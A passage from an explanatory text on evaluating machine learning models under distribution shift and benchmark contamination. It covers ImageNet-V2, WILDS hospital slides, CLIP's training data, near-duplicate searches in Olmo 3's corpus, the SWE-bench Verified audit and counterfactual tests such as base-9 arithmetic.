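$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')]$$

The third term, λ, includes an error on the target data, so measuring it requires correct answers for that data. Suppose a model uses length, width and height to decide whether an object holds at least 200 cm³, and is never wrong about boxes. The new objects are cones with the same distribution of measurements, so the first two terms are zero. For 40% of these measurements, a box holds at least 200 cm³ but a cone doesn't. No model with only these inputs can be right about both, so λ is at least 0.4. The model is wrong about 40% of the cones, and unlabelled measurements could not have revealed this, however many were collected.

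Ben-David and colleagues deal with this by assuming that λ is small, meaning that some model would do well in both settings. This is often reasonable. For example, people mostly agree on what counts as spam even though they receive different emails. *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, a review of methods for transferring models between settings, warns that the assumption can fail in biology and that using the extra data may then make the model worse. It cites a network meant to apply what it had learned from product images to everyday photographs. Accuracy on the photographs fell by 10% because the lighting, angles and backgrounds were too different.

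Even when λ is small, the formula gives only an upper limit on the target error. With a source error of 5%, a second term of 30% and a λ of 2%, the target error could be anything up to 37%, so a labelled test in the new setting is still necessary.

### ImageNet-V2: a new test set from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether image models that had done well on the ImageNet test for years would do as well on new pictures from the same source. They found that building a new test set is harder than it sounds. They collected photographs from the website Flickr, as the makers of ImageNet had done, and limited them to a similar period. Paid annotators then followed the original instructions to pick out the photographs that showed the right object. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers chose ten photographs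 that annotators had accepted about as often as the original ones.

Accuracy on the new test was 11 to 14 points lower. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, although the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and his co-authors considered three explanations:

- Chance. With 10,000 pictures, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most 1 point, so chance cannot explain the drop.
- Overuse of the old test. Researchers had tuned their models against the same pictures for almost a decade. If that had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact, every extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. A penalty that was equal for all models would escape this check.
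- A difference between the old and new pictures. This was the explanation they favoured.

To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they built two more test sets from the same candidates:

| Pictures chosen for each class | Average share of annotators who accepted a picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted about as often as the originals | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of annotators | 85% | −3.2 points |
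| The ten with the highest acceptance | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures from Flickr, but the average result varies by almost 14 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each picture, so the share who accepted it was a rough estimate. The new candidates probably included more unclear pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed many. A new picture that eight out of ten annotators accepted was therefore more likely than an old one with the same score to be an unclear picture whose score was too high by chance. When 40 people judged each picture, they accepted the old test's pictures 85.2% of the time and the new test's 80.7%. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues explained all but 3.6 points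 (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from slightly harder pictures. The accuracies are for models from 2018 and earlier, but anyone who writes a second version of a test can still make it harder by accident.

### Tumours in slides from another hospital

The inputs change much more clearly in one of the WILDS tasks, where a model decides whether a 96-by-96-pixel image of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The images come from five Dutch hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Half of the images contain tumours, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

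In the original 2020 results, a standard network trained on images from three hospitals scored 93.2% on held-out images from those hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new one. Koh and colleagues also checked whether the new hospital's slides were just harder to classify. When they moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose, which suggests that the network did worse mainly because the slides were unfamiliar.

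The 93.2% is probably too high. Miller and colleagues report that the held-out images come from the same 30 slides as the training images, which is the kind of leak described above. Part of the 23-point gap might therefore also appear with new patients at the training hospitals. A more recent study, *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), avoids this by using different patients for training, validation and internal testing. It also notes that all five hospitals belong to a single data collection, so even the test on a new hospital doesn't use independently collected data.

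*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the standard network and still found the drop, from 96.6% on held-out images from the three familiar hospitals to 78.7% and 67.3% on the two others. Neither new hospital influenced the choice of model. But the network is a 2016 design trained from scratch, so the result does not show how the best current models would do.

The final test hospital supplied 85,054 images. If they were all independent, Hoeffding's margin of error would be about 0.5 points, but it would apply only to further images from that hospital. A claim about new hospitals in general would rest on a sample of two, whose results differ by 11 points.

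### A shortcut in comment moderation

An average can also hide a shortcut, as in the cubes-only example, where a wrong rule was perfect on every training case. WILDS includes a real example, in which the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Earlier research had shown that models for this task learn to associate toxicity with any mention of certain groups, such as Muslims or women. This association helps them classify some training comments but leads them to misclassify harmless ones.

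Koh and colleagues divided the test comments by which groups they mentioned and whether they were toxic. A standard model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in the worst category. An ordinary held-out test would have given only the overall figure. A training method that gives more weight to the category with the largest error raised accuracy in the worst category to 70.0%, still far below the average.

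Low accuracy in one category could mean that the model uses a shortcut or that those comments are harder to judge. A more direct test for a shortcut is to replace "Christian" with "Muslim" in a harmless comment and see whether the model's prediction changes.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Since shifted tests are expensive, it would be convenient if the ordinary score predicted the shifted one. It often does. Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 image models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to the neural networks of 2021. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts, the points lay almost on a straight line:

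| Shift | Models | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, with pretraining on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, without pretraining | 63 | 0.536 |

Models that were more accurate on the held-out data were also more accurate on the shifted data, but almost all models did worse on the shifted data than on the held-out data. The line therefore usually differed from the one on which the two accuracies are equal.

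The fit is best after a change of scale called the probit, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of why. Suppose each neural network has a skill s and each picture a difficulty. If all the pictures in a test have the same difficulty μ, the accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(s - \mu)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The probit reverses Φ and returns s − μ, so making every picture harder by the same amount moves all networks down by the same distance on that scale. In percentage points, the weaker networks lose more. If μ rises from 0 to 0.5, a network with 95% accuracy falls to 87%, but one with 84% falls to 69%. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, where better models lost slightly less. The full version lets difficulty vary within each test and also produces a straight line.

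Someone who has tested several models on both distributions can use the line to predict roughly how a new model will do on the shifted data from its score on the ordinary held-out data. But the line has to come from measurements on that particular shift, and for some shifts it does not exist.

The hospital slides are the clearest exception. Among models with about 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Someone who chose a model by its accuracy on the training hospitals could therefore have ended up with the best or the worst one for the new hospital. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strongly varying the training images, for example in colour, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

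CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added were another exception, with an R² of only 0.44. Miller and colleagues proposed an explanation based on a simplified mathematical setting, in which they proved that a line appears when the shift is unrelated to the models' particular weaknesses and the data keep the same pattern of variation. Ordinary noise changes that pattern because it affects each pixel separately, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When they added noise with the same pattern as the photographs, the R² rose to 0.93.

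Sometimes models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can cause this. A model that fits wrongly labelled examples has to rely on something other than the real signal, such as details of the background. This may do little harm while the backgrounds stay the same, but errors grow when the backgrounds change. For simple linear models, they prove that the error on shifted data must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the irrelevant features. Shortcuts can cause the same reversal.

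### Biology in 2025 and 2026

Biologists now use image models to identify species and diagnose diseases, often at sites that supplied no training data. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), an opinion article in PLOS Biology, argues that benchmark scores provide very little information about how well models perform in such uses. A benchmark can support a claim about a new site only if its images vary in the same way as images from that site. In wildlife camera images, distance, angle, background and the presence of other animals can combine in so many ways that no test set covers them all.

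In a 2020 study, a network trained on more than 3 million wildlife photographs from 18 American studies reached about 97% accuracy on data like its training data. Its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. In 2025 work on bird flocks, the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked their output by hand.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude that most, if not all, current measures of transfer between settings are severely misleading outside tightly limited tasks. That goes too far for ranking models, since Miller's lines fit many shifts well, but it is much more convincing for predicting accuracy. Even on ImageNet-V2, where the ranking barely changed, every model lost more than 10 points. Their article contains no new measurements, and 36% is the worst of several results, so we can't use either to estimate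 the typical drop in 2026.

They recommend that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also want papers to link to online tools where readers can try a model on their own labelled pictures. Until better benchmarks exist, they consider testing on data from the intended setting the only true evaluation.

Sometimes nobody knows the correct answers for the data a model is meant to be used on. Rachel Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a model that researchers trained and tested on 22 million enzymes and then used to predict what 450 enzymes of unknown function do. The work appeared in a leading journal, but later checks found many errors. A good score on known enzymes could not rule this out, because enzymes whose function biologists already know may differ from the rest. Testing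 even a small random sample of the new predictions in the laboratory would have given a direct estimate of the error rate.

### How to read a drop

When accuracy falls in a new setting, the cases may be harder, the inputs may look different, the rule linking inputs to labels may have changed, or the model may have relied on a shortcut that fails there. Each cause needs a different remedy, and several causes can occur together.

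| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Train on some of the new data as well and test on the rest | Accuracy stays low |
| Changed inputs | Do the same, or make the new inputs look like the old ones, for example by correcting the colours | Accuracy recovers |
| Changed rule | Ask the same experts to label old and new cases with nearly identical inputs | The correct answers differ |
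| Shortcut | Change the suspected feature and leave the real evidence alone | The prediction changes when it shouldn't |

Training on some of the shifted data can change the estimated size of the drop as well as its explanation. In the WILDS dataset of treated cells, accuracy was 35.9% on held-out images from the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, an apparent loss of 6 points. The researchers then replaced some of the training data with images from the new batches, keeping the total the same. Accuracy on the remaining images from those batches was 39.8%, so unfamiliar batches had lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The simple comparison underestimated the loss because the new batches contained fewer cells of a rare type that the model classified less accurately.

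Pictures that are harder for a model are not necessarily harder for people. When Recht and colleagues repeated their experiment with CIFAR-10, the models were 3 to 15 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures, but a small test with human volunteers found no significant difference in accuracy between the original and new pictures.

A changed rule is easy to mistake for harder cases, because accuracy can stay low even after the model is trained on some of the new data. This would happen with the cones if nobody recorded their shape.

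## Finding out what a model trained on the web has already seen

Researchers can test a model on data from a new hospital or a new camera because they control what goes into the training data. Evaluators usually have no such control over a model trained on a large part of the web. Even if someone writes a new test question without copying it from anywhere, the training data may contain the same question with different names and numbers, so the model may have effectively seen it already.

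### Drawings in CLIP's training data

Researchers have examined this most directly in image-text models, by rebuilding the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is trained on captioned pictures from the web. It turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to give matching pairs similar embeddings. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

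Networks trained on ImageNet photographs do badly on drawings of the same objects. CLIP does much better, and many researchers took this as a sign of out-of-distribution generalisation. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a simpler explanation, that CLIP's training data contained near copies of the test pictures. The study retrained CLIP without the images that resembled the test pictures more closely than ImageNet's images do. The retrained models lost no significant accuracy.

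The pruned collection still contained plenty of drawings, however. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimate that at least 6.4% of it consisted of renditions, their word for sketches, paintings and graphics with simplified textures. They therefore removed the whole style. They started with 200 million captioned web images from the LAION collection, labelled 19,000 by hand, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Keeping only the images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million images that are mostly photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of the same size:

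| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images, of which an estimated 8–14% are renditions | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on a random sample of the same size, though it was slightly more accurate on photographs. The ratio between their accuracies on renditions stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs seems unlikely to close the gap. Most of CLIP's advantage on drawings therefore came from the drawings in its training data.

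Some of the accuracy on renditions carried over from photographs. Guessing among hundreds of classes would give less than 1%, far below 17.8%, and models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. However, the filter was only about 98% precise and may have left up to a million unsuitable images in LAION-Natural.

### Splitting test images by what CLIP learned

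Retraining a model on filtered data is expensive. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used a cheaper method, which sorts the test images instead. For each image they measured how closely CLIP had already aligned it with its correct label before any further training. If u is the embedding of the image and v the embedding of the label, the score is their cosine similarity:

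$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Below 0.15 many labels were wrong, and above 0.4 the label often appeared as text in the picture, so Teterwak and colleagues discarded both groups. They split the rest at 0.21 and called the poorly aligned part DomainBed-OOP, for "out of pretraining". Next they fine-tuned CLIP on some styles of image and tested it on a style left out of the fine-tuning, averaging the results over five datasets:

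| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| A model also trained on the test style | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row shows that the poorly aligned images are partly just harder, often because the object takes up little of the picture. But the gap between CLIPood and the model trained on the test style also grew, from 6 points to 19. The gap varies widely with the type of image. On poorly aligned wildlife photographs, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the other model scored 83.2%. On poorly aligned office objects, CLIPood did slightly better than the other model, so the difficulty there seems to come from the images themselves.

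The name "out of pretraining" is too strong. A low score means that CLIP learned the link between image and label poorly, but the training data may still contain many similar pictures. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also relies on alignment scores, because the training data of most image-text models are secret. Its 40,000 yes-or-no questions concern familiar objects that look unusual or have little to do with the main scene. Ten current models did worse on these questions than on ordinary images. This too is evidence that models learn such images badly, but it doesn't establish that they have never seen similar ones.

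### Searching an open corpus

The most direct method is to search the training text. Developers usually look for strings it shares with the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 matching words, and for GPT-4 it looked for matches of 50 characters. Both searches can miss a test question that repeats a training example with new names and numbers.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such near matches in all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a language model with a public training corpus. They computed an embedding for every text, selected the texts with the highest cosine similarity to each test item, and had another language model judge whether each was a semantic duplicate of the item. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words, poses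 a more general one, or supplies the idea needed for the solution. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contains a function that does this with different code and names.

The reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which had reported results on that benchmark, has since fixed the error. Semantic duplicates were far more common. Every MBPP problem had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

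The 76% figure should be treated with some caution. A problem counts towards it if any of its 100 closest matches in any of five datasets is judged a duplicate, so even a low error rate in the judging model could inflate it. If errors were independent, a false-match rate of 1% would give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of problems at least one false match among 100 candidates. In a manual check, the judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs, though a stronger model then rechecked the pairs it had accepted. A safer figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems whose single closest match was a duplicate. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the close matches sampled were duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since the judging model also missed real duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

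It takes an experiment to tell whether a test item found in the corpus changed the model's answers. For example, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* pretrained small models on web text mixed with a known number of copies of the mathematics test MATH. Scores rose with the number of copies, and the gains came from memorisation.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

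Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the matter from the other end and asked which documents had made a given answer more likely. The exact method would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

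$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here L(x) is the model's error on document x, and its gradient ∇L(x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this error fastest. Training on x moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H describes how sharply the total training error curves, and −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would move if x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this by the gradient of f, the logarithm of the answer's probability, estimates how much f would change.

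Even this estimate takes about as much computation for one question as pretraining the whole model. Ruis and colleagues therefore handled the questions in batches and ranked a sample of 5 million short documents. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

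The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often explained the method. The top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers were different. In terms of the box example, the models seem to have relied on pages that explain length times width times height rather than on one that gives the volume of the 3 × 5 × 7 box.

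Alternatively, the documents that supplied the answers may be so rare that the sample missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the sample contained the results of intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these documents were not among the most influential. However, they ignored the fine-tuning data and chose only types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The result shows that a language model can learn a procedure from its training text, but not how often a current model does so on harder problems.

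### Writing new questions

An evaluator who cannot see the corpus can write questions after the developers have finished collecting it. The exact wording then cannot be in the training data unless it happens to match older text. The evaluator needs to know the cutoff date for post-training as well as pretraining, since fine-tuning data are often more recent. Once the questions are public, developers may train newer models on them, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend continuously refreshed benchmarks.

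New questions may also be harder than the old ones, which was the main difficulty with ImageNet-V2. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to rule this out by building GSM1k to closely match GSM8k, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems from 2021. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, and 1,205 remained after several rounds of checking and a step that matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8k.

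Zhang and colleagues checked the match in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%.
- In 15 minutes, annotators solved 4.1 of the old problems on average and 4.4 of the new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, for which contamination with GSM8k was not a concern, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models, especially those in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With 1,205 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a gap of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

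Memorisation explained only part of the scores, even for the weaker models. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. These results are now dated, since the best models had passed 95% on GSM8k by mid-2024, but the method still works for harder subjects.

### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

When the training corpus is secret, evaluators can also try to get a model to recite the test from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes such an audit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. The original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

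OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 could see the solution, another model checked that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three questioned models reproduced the original repair or details of the task text for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

OpenAI also found faults in the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally good programmer who has not seen the fix will probably fail. In one case the tests required a parameter called edit_only. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included a remark that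 the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the model solved all of them by recall, that would account for 6.2 points of its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). Some may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI does not estimate what share of the tasks is contaminated. Reciting a solution proves that a model has seen it, but a model may also have seen solutions it fails to recite, so the method can't measure that share.

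Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well.

### When only the neighbourhood is familiar

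In a harder case, the model has never seen the test items, but its training data contain many problems of the same kind. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or near matches of the items in one half, with worked solutions by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

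| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies (copied half / other half) | After near matches (matched half / other half) | Control, before and after near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 87.5% / 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (paraphrased puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

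The MuSR result shows that a twin such as GSM1k can miss contamination that raises scores on both benchmarks. If the copied half were the old public benchmark and the other half its fresh twin, an evaluator would find a gap of less than one point and conclude that contamination had no effect, although the fine-tuning had raised both scores by more than 20 points. Similarly, the leading models' small gaps on GSM1k show that these models had not merely memorised GSM8k, but not how well they would have done without thousands of similar problems in training.

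Training on texts about similar topics was not enough to produce the gain. Fine-tuning on the corpus texts closest to MuSR, excluding duplicates, gave an accuracy of at most 68.6% on the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation shallow when gains reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence for the lack of gains on related benchmarks is weaker. The control for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance (about 24%) from the start, which would have made a modest improvement hard to detect. For MBPP, the near matches raised the score on the control by almost 12 points. ZebraLogic showed no gain that could carry over, and Olmo 3 had already seen about half of that test.

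They also tried to imitate a realistic amount of exposure. In the search for MBPP duplicates, about 4 in every 10,000 training texts had matched a given test item, so they added four near matches of each of 125 MuSR items to a training set of 10,000 examples. On the other 125 items, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained without the near matches. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version without near matches got worse during training. The amount of exposure may also be too high to be realistic, since near matches of one benchmark made up 5% of the training set. In a real corpus, one text can be a near match for several test items, so the same rate per item can come from fewer texts.

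### Does this count as generalisation?

Spiesberger and colleagues call it "hidden interpolation" when a model succeeds by filling in between examples that nobody had noticed were in its training data. They use "interpolation" more loosely than the convex hull definition does. Whether such success counts as generalisation depends on what the person asking wants to know.

A user may care only about the result. A programmer who asks for a function that flattens a list wants working code, and it doesn't matter to them if the web contains hundreds of similar functions. Developers can deliberately aim to bring every common task into the training distribution, which Spiesberger and colleagues accept as a valid goal. The user can then judge the model on a sample of their own requests, as in an ordinary held-out test.

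If every problem in a benchmark has a near match in the corpus, a high score is not enough to predict how well the model will do on problems without one. Similarly, the ReLU network and the linear model with logarithms both do well on boxes in the training range, but only the linear model is right about the cube of side 20. The choice between them doesn't matter to someone who only ever measures small boxes, but someone who has to predict the error on large boxes can't do so from the score on small ones.

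The two answers are easier to reconcile once we know how similar a text must be to count as a near match. Under the definition used in the Olmo 3 search, even a text that only supplies the idea for a solution is a duplicate. The pages on slopes that Ruis and colleagues found could then count as contamination for every slope question, yet a student who learns the formula from such a page and applies it to new points has generalised in the ordinary sense. It is more informative to measure how far a gain extends to other tasks than to decide whether a page counts as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting each benchmark together with a related one on which the model scores well above chance. If new training data raise the first score and leave the second unchanged, the improvement is a poor basis for predicting performance on anything else.

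## Altering familiar tasks to separate a general method from recall

An evaluator can also build a related test by changing one rule of a task that a model does well. If the change makes the usual answer wrong, a model that relies on recall will fail, while a model with a general method can still succeed. The evaluator doesn't need access to the training data, so this kind of test is useful for models whose developers keep that data secret.

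### One sum in two number bases

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and its places are worth 1, 9 and 81 instead of 1, 10 and 100. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10, so the column gives 0 and carries 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 25, 62 is 56, and their sum, 81, is 100 in base 9.

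The wrong answers are informative too:

| Answer | How a model could arrive at it | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Ordinary addition | It ignored the new base |
| 90 | New rule in the right-hand column, old rule in the left | It slipped back into base 10 |
| 80 | Wrote the 0 but did not carry the 1 | It made a mistake in carrying |
| 108 | Added in base 10, then converted 89 to base 9 | It took the given numbers to be in base 10 |
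| 81 | Converted both numbers, added them, and stopped | It forgot to convert the result back |

A single wrong answer proves little, since two different mistakes can produce the same number, but a model that gives the base-10 answer to hundreds of such sums is probably defaulting to base-10 addition. The test also needs sums whose answers differ between the two bases. For example, 12 + 23 is 35 in both, so the answer doesn't show which method the model used.

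Before attributing an error to recall, the evaluator has to check that the model understood the change. One way is to ask which number follows 18 in base 9. A model that answers 19 instead of 20 has not understood the rule. A model that answers 20 but still adds 27 and 62 to get 89 understands the rule but fails to apply it.

### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this design to 11 tasks, including arithmetic, logic, drawing, guitar chords and chess. For programming, they invented a language called ThonPy, identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of PaLM-2, with and without a request to think step by step.

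In the chess task, Wu and colleagues asked language models whether a four-move opening was legal, first from the normal starting position and then with the knights and bishops swapped. Normally White can open by moving the knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, a bishop stands on g1 and no knight can reach f3 in one move, but the knight now on f1 can move to g3. To check that the models understood the setup, they also asked where the knights and bishops start.

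The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the normal versions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain most of its drops in score.

The models also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so how often a base appears in text seems to have mattered more than how close it is to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But models that were better at the normal tasks were usually better at the altered ones too, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall can coexist in one model.

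A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a milder change in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8k into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The difference was tiny for the strongest models, and GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and new problems. Small drops are hard to interpret because a score of 90% on the 100 original problems has a margin of error of about 6 points.

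The drops were much larger when the researchers added a remark that has no effect on the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. With such remarks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 95% to 77%. The calculation was the same, but the models had to recognise that a number was irrelevant, and school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers. The researchers did not measure how often people make the same mistake.

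These scores describe models that are now two to three years old. Later studies have used newer models and harder alterations.

### Rules the model has to discover

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept the altered rules secret and asked eight models to work out the rules from short records of games. In the chess task, eight kinds of pieces moved on boards of varying size. Some followed normal rules, such as moving one square in any direction, and others followed special ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

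Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one of the special chess rules, models that answer directly, such as GPT-4o, got 55–65% right, but reasoning models such as o3 scored below 25%. Jin and colleagues argue that a wrong assumption early in a chain of reasoning can cause errors in later steps.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Two of the four reasoning models have only 32 billion parameters and a third is a "mini" version, so size may explain part of the gap. The special rules are also more complicated than the normal ones, and the model may see a piece move as few as three times, which can leave several rules possible. This test requires the model to discover a rule from examples, whereas the base-9 test states the rule in the prompt.

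### Ordinary problems in rare programming languages

Programming allows a larger change than a new number base, because the same problem can be set in a language that hardly anyone uses. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. They set each problem in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or challenges but which can, in principle, express any program that Python can.

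The prompt contained the problem and documentation of the language, and a solution counted only if it passed all six hidden tests. The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Reported scores on the same problems in Python and JavaScript were between 98.8% and 100%. In the rare languages, no model scored above 6.2% on its first attempt, and none ever solved a problem above the easiest level.

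Adding three solved examples to the prompt made almost no difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the scores in their table imply a gain of only about 0.25 points. Running the programs and letting the model make up to five repairs helped more. With this feedback, GPT-5.4 solved nine Befunge-98 problems instead of two, which gave it the best score in the study, 11.2%.

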